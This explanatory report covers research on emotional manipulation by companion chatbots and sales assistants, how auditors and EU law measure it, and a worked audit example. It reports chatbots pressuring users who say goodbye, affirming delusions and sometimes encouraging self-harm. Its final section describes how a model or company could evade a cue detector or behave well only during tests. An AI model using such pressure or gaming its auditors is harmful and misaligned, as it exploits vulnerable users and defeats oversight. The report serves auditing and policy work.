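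Auditors who have only transcripts can do less. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales pushes with 79% accuracy on a test set where guessing would score 50%, while language-model judges without special training averaged at most 62%. When a company told its assistant to hide its sales goal, detectors trained only on cases where the goal wasn't hidden could barely tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model itself. Training a model to win approval leaves no instruction to find, so a transcript may show that a user was manipulated but not why.

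## Auditing companion chatbots in use

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when users stay longer. An outside auditor can talk to a chatbot without seeing how the company trained it, but has to decide which behaviors to count as manipulation. An affectionate reply is not evidence of manipulation by itself, because users come to these apps for warmth.

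### Why saying goodbye is a good test

A user who says goodbye has stated a wish to leave, so an auditor can compare the chatbot's reply with that wish instead of guessing what the user wants. Time spent in an app doesn't show whether the user wanted to leave, because people also stay when they are enjoying themselves. The test isn't perfect, since someone who types "I should probably sleep" may be hoping for a reason to stay up.

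An audit that relies on farewell messages covers only some exits. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish. The share passed half in the longest conversations, partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include a word like "bye".

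### The audit of 1,200 farewells

De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. After that, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list and recorded the next reply. They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats couldn't affect later ones.

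| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Rough 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | 52% to 66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | 50% to 64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | 25% to 38% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | 21% to 33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real users get such a reply, because every app counts equally, regardless of how many users it has, and GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every conversation.

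Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt about leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Coercion | Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% |
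| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. None of the six tactics is social proof. "Fear of missing out" here means hinting that the user will miss something by leaving, regardless of what other people are doing.

The coders agreed almost perfectly (alpha was at least 0.91 for every app), far better than annotators do on most manipulative tactics. This is probably because a goodbye makes it obvious what the user wants and because the coders had devised the categories themselves. The most common category is also the most debatable, since a human friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. Excluding that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies used another tactic.

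De Freitas and colleagues describe these messages as appearing precisely when a user tries to leave, but they coded only the reply to the goodbye, so they can't rule out that a needy character might plead in every message. The audit also can't show that the companies wanted these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a user's description of a jealous boyfriend. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

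### Experiments with an invented companion

The audit had no human users, so it couldn't show whether the replies keep people in the app. To test that, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to pick one of three farewell messages. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

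| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Coercion | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies produced more engagement than the neutral one on all three measures. The paper's claim that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

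Many of those messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written at least once more. The person repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of them, was polite in 42.8%, continued out of curiosity in only 30.5%, and objected in 14.8%. One person told the needy version of Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" increased time, messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain any of the increases.

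A second experiment with 1,160 people tested the same hint after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes, and it worked equally well after both. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and didn't change enjoyment. But curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages, so most of the effect probably has another cause. People may have stayed because "I want to say one more thing" leaves a conversation unfinished, while the neutral reply ("Goodbye and take care") closes it. A better control would invite an answer without emotional pressure, for example by asking what time the user wants to talk tomorrow.

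The participants also hadn't decided to leave. The software told them to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue.

### What people hold against the company

For the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,186 people and kept the 1,137 who passed attention checks. Each read a two-line exchange from a fictional app, then rated from 0 to 100 whether they would quit the app, whether they would speak badly of it, and whether the company was liable.

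| Reply to the goodbye | Would quit | Would speak badly of it | Company liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Coercion | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Neediness | 70 | 62 | 76 |
| Pressure to answer | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 |

Coercion and neediness also made people more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out, the tactic that had kept people longest, did not significantly change any of these ratings, although people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that watches only complaints and cancellations would so have little reason to remove this tactic. But these people were imagining an app they had never used, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may forgive much more.

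### From staying longer to being harmed

The audit shows that real apps send these replies, and the experiments show that such replies can delay people from leaving a chat with an invented companion. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure how long real users stay, or whether staying harms them. An extra 82 seconds is trivial once but would add up to about eight hours a year if it happened every day, though users might also learn to ignore the trick.

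Pressing users to stay after they say they want to leave is a plausible process harm. Evidence of outcome harms, such as dependence or distorted beliefs, has to come from people who use chatbots for much longer than 15 minutes.

### Logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them

The most detailed record so far comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. Some users uploaded their logs through a survey whose questions were all optional. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs.

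The team wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time, and its agreement beyond chance (0.57) was close to that among the coders themselves (0.61). It did worse on some rare codes. For example, people confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts.

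Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. In 3.6%, they claimed that other people admired the user or would, which is a form of social proof. After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% of cases in one place and a third in another.

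These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because everyone in the study had reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The logs are good evidence that a chatbot can affirm a delusion across thousands of messages, but they can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have become deluded anyway.

The link with engagement is also hard to interpret. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to turn to romance. The goodbye experiments avoid this problem by assigning the chatbot's reply at random.

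Better samples are difficult to get because the conversations are private. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are instead studying court documents and simulated users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Court cases are an even more selective sample because they begin with an allegation of harm. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases. These records would be most useful alongside a random sample of ordinary conversations.

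### Trials that last for weeks

The strongest evidence on dependence comes from a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

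People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people who had talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6). Moderate warmth had the largest effects. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the moderately warm versions.

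Kirk and colleagues also used a goodbye as a test, but for the opposite purpose. People could skip the farewell at the end of the study, so the researchers treated saying goodbye as a sign of attachment. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't. Warm versions of the chatbot did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, so politeness may explain some of them.

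The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the weeks they felt sadder about conversations ending but liked the AI less. That figure is not alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people would fit this description if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. The difference between groups is more informative. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. This is fairly good evidence that warmth can make people want an AI more than they enjoy it, but it falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

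Four weeks with a warm version did not improve or damage emotional or social health. The estimates were precise enough that a difference of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely.

Longer studies suggest some harm but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. But the links were tiny, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the links may exist because lonely people turn to chatbots.

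A randomised trial supports the idea that AI can displace human company, though it did not study companion apps. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. They had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help instead. If the effect is real, an assistant can reduce human contact without manipulating anyone. However, more people dropped out of the one-day group, and everyone knew which group they were in.

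### Attachment, addiction and relief from loneliness

A 2026 review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their team disputes the terms that many of these studies use. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence establishes neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

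By that standard, the sadness Kirk and colleagues measured is one of the four parts of attachment, and staying 82 seconds after a goodbye is not addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. But the Impram and Szabo review was not exhaustive and covered work only up to 2025. It concludes that researchers have not demonstrated attachment or addiction, which doesn't rule out either.

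Other trials also suggest that companions are not inherently addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a five-week study in which regular users became more attached to a chatbot but not more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than a companion.

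Companions can also help users. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Dolan mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the app helped. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the relief may be brief, because warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation but this benefit shrank over the month. The same app could both comfort and manipulate a user, so evidence of a benefit doesn't excuse a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

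### A repeatable audit

Auditors can make the farewell test more informative by scripting several kinds of user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a way to do this with Replika. The researchers built personas for groups at higher risk, had experts check them, and collected 1,674 dialogues. A separate program scored each simulated message for whether it fitted the persona before sending it to the app. An audit for manipulation should also include matched pairs of users, such as a lonely user and an otherwise identical one with friends.

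The personas should use the app that customers use. Developers can often reach the same model through a separate interface, but that version may lack the app's instructions, memory and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) graded ChatGPT's consumer version and its developer version separately for this reason.

Four exchanges are too few to represent a relationship. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of ten models with varied personas, found that safety risks increased as conversations went on. Auditors could therefore have a persona say goodbye after 4 exchanges, after 40, and after a week of daily conversations. If the chatbot resists, the persona should repeat the goodbye, and the auditor should count the attempts until the chatbot accepts it. This count measures obstruction more directly than minutes in the app.

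Chatbots vary their replies, so each script needs several runs, but adding personas usually provides more information than adding runs. Suppose runs with the same persona have a correlation of 0.2. Thirty personas with ten runs each give 300 conversations, but only as much information as about 107 independent ones. A hundred personas with three runs each also give 300 conversations, with as much information as about 214 independent ones.

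Coders should not know which app, model version or persona produced a reply. They should also code some replies from before the user says goodbye, mixed in at random, to check whether the pressure increases when the user tries to leave. Style can mislead coders. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* thought at first that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, then reread the reply and found that it kept repeating the same content in elaborate language. If a language model does the coding, people should check a sample of its labels for each tactic.

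Auditors should rerun the same scripts after every model update, because earlier results may no longer apply. Detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 20% to 30% takes about 290 independent conversations with each version. Using the same personas both times reduces that number. Keeping some scripts secret makes it harder for a company to fix only the conversations it expects.

Updates can also hurt users directly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced the reportedly colder GPT-5 in 2025. Reddit users are not typical, and angry posts do not establish clinical harm. Still, some users described the change as losing someone, so a company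 that removes a companion's manipulative habits should avoid removing the rest of its personality at the same time.

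## Deciding when the evidence shows manipulation

If a chatbot's replies pressure its users, the developer has to decide whether to change it, a regulator whether to open a case, and a court whether to order a penalty or damages. Their mistakes have different consequences, so evidence that should be enough for a developer to rewrite a chatbot may be far too weak to support a fine. Each law also requires proof of different things, and a measurement helps only if it is evidence for or against one of them.

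### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and an amending law of July 2026 did not change it, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

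The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities handle most others. If a retailer built the sleep-tablet assistant on another company's model, the case would normally go to a national authority. Some countries were slow to prepare, and in March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points.

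A case has to establish the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | Evidence that could prove it | Evidence that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | Checks showing that the assistant invents majorities or exaggerates dangers, especially when it has something to sell | A high count of emotional words |
| Distorted behaviour | A randomised comparison with an honest version, measuring what people bought and what they understood | A shift in opinion, which a good argument can also cause |
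| Significant harm | Medical, financial or complaint records, or a sound estimate of likely injuries and losses | A small loss in a safe experiment |

In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, "purposefully" also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, even if no person meant to manipulate. Comparing a system's behavior before and after it is trained on human approval could therefore provide evidence of such a technique. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions, and ordinary factual errors may too. A company could dismiss one false claim about what most people think or do as an error, but it would have much more trouble explaining why its assistant makes such claims mainly when it earns a commission.

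The second element covers systems that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect. Internal documents could prove the aim without any experiment. To prove the effect, an authority has to show that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission counts understanding the options, risks and benefits as part of an informed decision, so researchers should ask people what they know about the tablet's side effects as well as whether they bought it.

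An authority need not prove that a given share of people changed their behaviour, because the guidelines take the idea of an "average" person from EU consumer law, where it "is not a statistical test". It can also consider specific individuals when a system tailors its pressure to them. The guidelines do call for scientific knowledge and data on real behaviour, so experiments can be useful evidence. But *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding. A court may therefore read the Act differently.

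Harm is the hardest element to prove by experiment. Akbulut and colleagues measured outcomes below the Act's threshold for ethical reasons. The European Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the victims are. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent to the point of suicidal behaviour could meet the test, but a merely engaging one would not. Keeping someone for an extra 82 seconds after a goodbye falls far short by itself. Process harm alone does not break this law, since the guidelines exempt a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking.

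Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A violation also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Matched messages are the natural test because they show whether an assistant pushes harder when a customer mentions debt. Under the guidelines, over-indebtedness can qualify as a vulnerability but loneliness can't, though a case about lonely users could still proceed under 5(1)(a).

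### Rules about fake popularity and companion chatbots

Consumer law is easier to enforce because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take. Its blacklist also bans some practices whatever their effect, including fake reviews, misrepresented social endorsements and false claims that an offer is about to end. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and knowingly buying fake followers or views to exaggerate commercial influence.

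Checking whether the reviewers or followers exist can be enough to show a violation of these rules, without an experiment. However, "Most people your age already take it" is neither a review nor a follower count, so an authority might have to pursue it as an ordinary misleading claim. Neither set of rules requires companies to count their unsupported consensus claims, but EU traders that display reviews must tell customers whether and how they check that the reviewers used the product.

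Laws on companion chatbots mostly address self-harm and disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are talking to a machine. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a similar protocol and, when they know a user is a minor, to remind that user to take breaks. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction.

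An app could follow both state laws and still send users messages begging them not to leave. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that come much closer to the farewell test, because they would forbid companion services from obstructing users who want to exit. An auditor could check compliance by counting how many times a user has to say goodbye before the conversation ends.

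Regulators can also get companies to change their products without proving a violation. The Italian Competition Authority investigated three chatbot providers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, over inaccurate answers. It accepted commitments from them and closed the cases without finding an infringement. Accepting commitments is a quick way to fix a product, but it sets no precedent about what counts as manipulation.

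### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

The most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these obligations. The code is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A provider that breaches the obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

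The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories assess this risk before release, so they don't need to identify a victim. The relevant evidence is how much the model changes minds over several turns, how much personal data adds to the effect, whether people notice the manipulation, and how many people someone could reach with the model.

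Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. Before release, they send the AI Office a report containing all relevant evaluation results, the reasons they consider the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss a rare cue. If 9% of responses contained one, five samples would include an example only about 38% of the time.

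Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To qualify, a model must present no new risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The benchmarks are a weak safeguard against manipulation if they only score text. The condition on known differences is stronger because it covers propensities. A developer that has just trained a model on users' approval would struggle to argue that it knows of no relevant difference.

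### How developers and the UK institute test for it

Google DeepMind has the most explicit public threshold. In September 2025 it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Testing a model against this definition requires a number, so the company sets lower alert thresholds, intended to warn before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached neither an alert threshold nor the critical level in the November 2025 results. Google DeepMind called both the level and its assessment exploratory.

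Two features of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) limit which cases this threshold covers. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit the model, so a model that learns to flatter users without anyone intending it does not fit this category well. It also requires a new assessment of later versions only when their capabilities or performance have materially increased. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update might not have required a new assessment, since the problem was the model's behavior toward users. The April 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe risks, but not for manipulation.

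OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework rated models on persuasion, and GPT-4o and o1 received a "medium" rating. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and said it would handle persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. After the GPT-4o episode, it began testing for problems closer to everyday manipulation. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These tests address a real harm, but they don't measure whether the model changes users' beliefs.

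Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for manipulation. But in January 2026, the company's researchers estimated from 1.5 million real conversations with Claude that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At a rate that low, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The study also measured only the potential for harm and did not follow users to see what they came to believe.

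The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the most weight to experiments with people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes five methods in order of increasing cost: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, simulated conversations, attacks by experts, monitoring real use, and randomised trials. She calls trials the gold standard because the effect of a message depends on who reads it. The institute has studied nearly 100,000 people. In one set of games with 16,000 participants, AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets from players who had an incentive not to tell an AI. This is evidence that the systems are skilled at deception, although a game with strangers is very different from medical advice. The institute's trials estimate effects but don't set a level at which a company should withhold a model.

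All three companies signed the EU code, so each must report a measurable tier for manipulation to the AI Office, regardless of what its own framework covers. These reports could make the companies much easier to compare, but only if outsiders can read them.

### Whether manipulation is a severe risk

The case for treating manipulation like cyberattacks or weapons depends mainly on scale. If a model changed the votes of 1% of 50 million users, that would be 500,000 votes, without any single conversation looking serious. Gausen adds that influence over people is a step in many other AI risks, such as a model persuading an employee to help it escape its developer's control. Companies are also more likely to pay for large human experiments if a release depends on the results.

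Evidence of severe harm is much weaker for manipulation than for cyberattacks. Conversations with Gemini 3 Pro changed people's opinions but had little effect on donations or purchases. A threshold based on how much a model changes people's minds also counts honest persuasion, so a model would move closer to it by getting better at explaining vaccines. The most practical objection is that a severe-risk threshold has to be high, so a model can stay below it and still guilt-trip thousands of lonely people. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below every threshold counts as acceptable.

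The category is still worth keeping because, without it, nobody would have to check for large-scale influence before release. But it is unsuitable for sales assistants and companion apps, which need a separate limit on how often they use manipulative cues and how much they change people's behavior.

### An audit of the supplement assistant

Suppose an auditor examines an assistant that recommends a sleep tablet and earns a commission users don't know about. The numbers here are invented. The auditor sets two limits in advance. If more than 2% of the assistant's responses contain a manipulative cue, the auditor must run an experiment. The assistant fails if at least two more users in every 100 buy the tablet than would with an honest assistant.

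A language-model judge flags 12% of 4,000 responses. Correcting for the judge's known errors lowers the rate to about 9%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 10.5%. That is well above 2%, so the auditor randomly assigns 12,000 people to three versions of the assistant.

| Version | Cue rate | Bought the tablet | Knew about the grogginess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current assistant | 9% | 15% | 31% |
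| Same selected facts, no flagged cues | About 0% | 14% | 33% |
| All relevant facts, commission disclosed, no cues | About 0% | 12% | 78% |

The current assistant sells three more tablets per 100 users than the honest one, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. The effect is almost certainly real but could be below the limit of two. If the auditor had no strong expectation beforehand, the probability that it exceeds two is about 90%. The last column supports the claim that users make less informed decisions.

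Whether 90% is enough depends on the cost of each error. If $C_{\text{alarm}}$ is the cost of acting against an acceptable assistant and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a manipulative one alone, the auditor should act when the probability of manipulation exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose a million people a year ask the assistant about sleep and the tablet costs €40. Three extra sales per 100 users would mean 30,000 purchases, or €1.2 million. If rewriting the assistant costs €200,000, the formula gives 0.2/1.4, or about 14%, so the developer should clearly rewrite it. The €1.2 million overstates the loss if some buyers sleep better. More importantly, the company collects part of that money, so missing the manipulation looks profitable if it counts only its own costs. That is a good reason to have someone else set the limits.

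A regulator that considers a wrongful fine nine times as bad as a missed one would need a 90% probability of manipulation to impose a fine, so this case would be borderline. It could ask for commitments on much weaker evidence. Under Article 5 the case would probably fail, because proving every element can't be more likely than proving the weakest one. If the chance of proving significant harm from a €40 tablet and some groggy mornings is 20%, the whole case has at most a 20% chance of succeeding, however good the experiment. Evidence of car crashes among groggy users could change that. A consumer-law case over an invented majority would be much easier to win.

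A single buyer who sues would have trouble proving that the manipulation caused their own purchase. Of every 15 people who bought from the current assistant, about 12 would have bought from the honest one too, assuming the manipulation put nobody off. The chance that it caused this buyer's purchase is therefore only about 20%, while civil courts commonly require a claim to be more likely true than not. The buyer would need individual evidence, such as a transcript in which they refuse the tablet until the assistant claims that everyone their age takes it.

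### Passing the test without changing the effect

The middle row of the table shows how a company could evade a cue detector. Deleting the flagged cues cuts the cue rate from 9% to about zero, but the assistant still sells two more tablets per 100 users than the honest version (interval 0.5 to 3.5). Most of the extra sales come from not mentioning the grogginess and the commission, and no cue detector looks for such omissions. The cues add one sale per 100 users, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so their effect is uncertain. Little more than a third of users would see a cue even in five-reply conversations, so the effect on those users could be larger.

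The company could also keep the pressure and change the words. "Every bad night does damage you may never undo" might become "Many people wish they had taken their sleep seriously sooner." The new sentence still hints at regret and social proof, but it contains no threat, deadline or stated majority. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained to get low scores from a judge may learn whatever forms of pressure the judge misses. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of cues is an unreliable guide to their effect, so a falling cue rate is weak evidence that the model is manipulating users less.

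A model might also behave well only during tests. The European Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique that Article 5 may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely. EU case law can also be used to deal with selective facts, because courts have held that the way a company presents even accurate information can mislead consumers.

Auditors can make cheating harder by writing the honest version themselves instead of rewriting the company's answer. They should keep the judge's instructions and some of the test questions secret, and have people label a fresh sample after each fix. Above all, they should measure sales again. If the cue rate has dropped to zero but the assistant still outsells the honest version by nearly as much as before, the company has improved its score without fixing the problem. Repeating a 12,000-person experiment after every update would be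 expensive, so auditors could reserve it for changes to the assistant's instructions, commission or training rewards.
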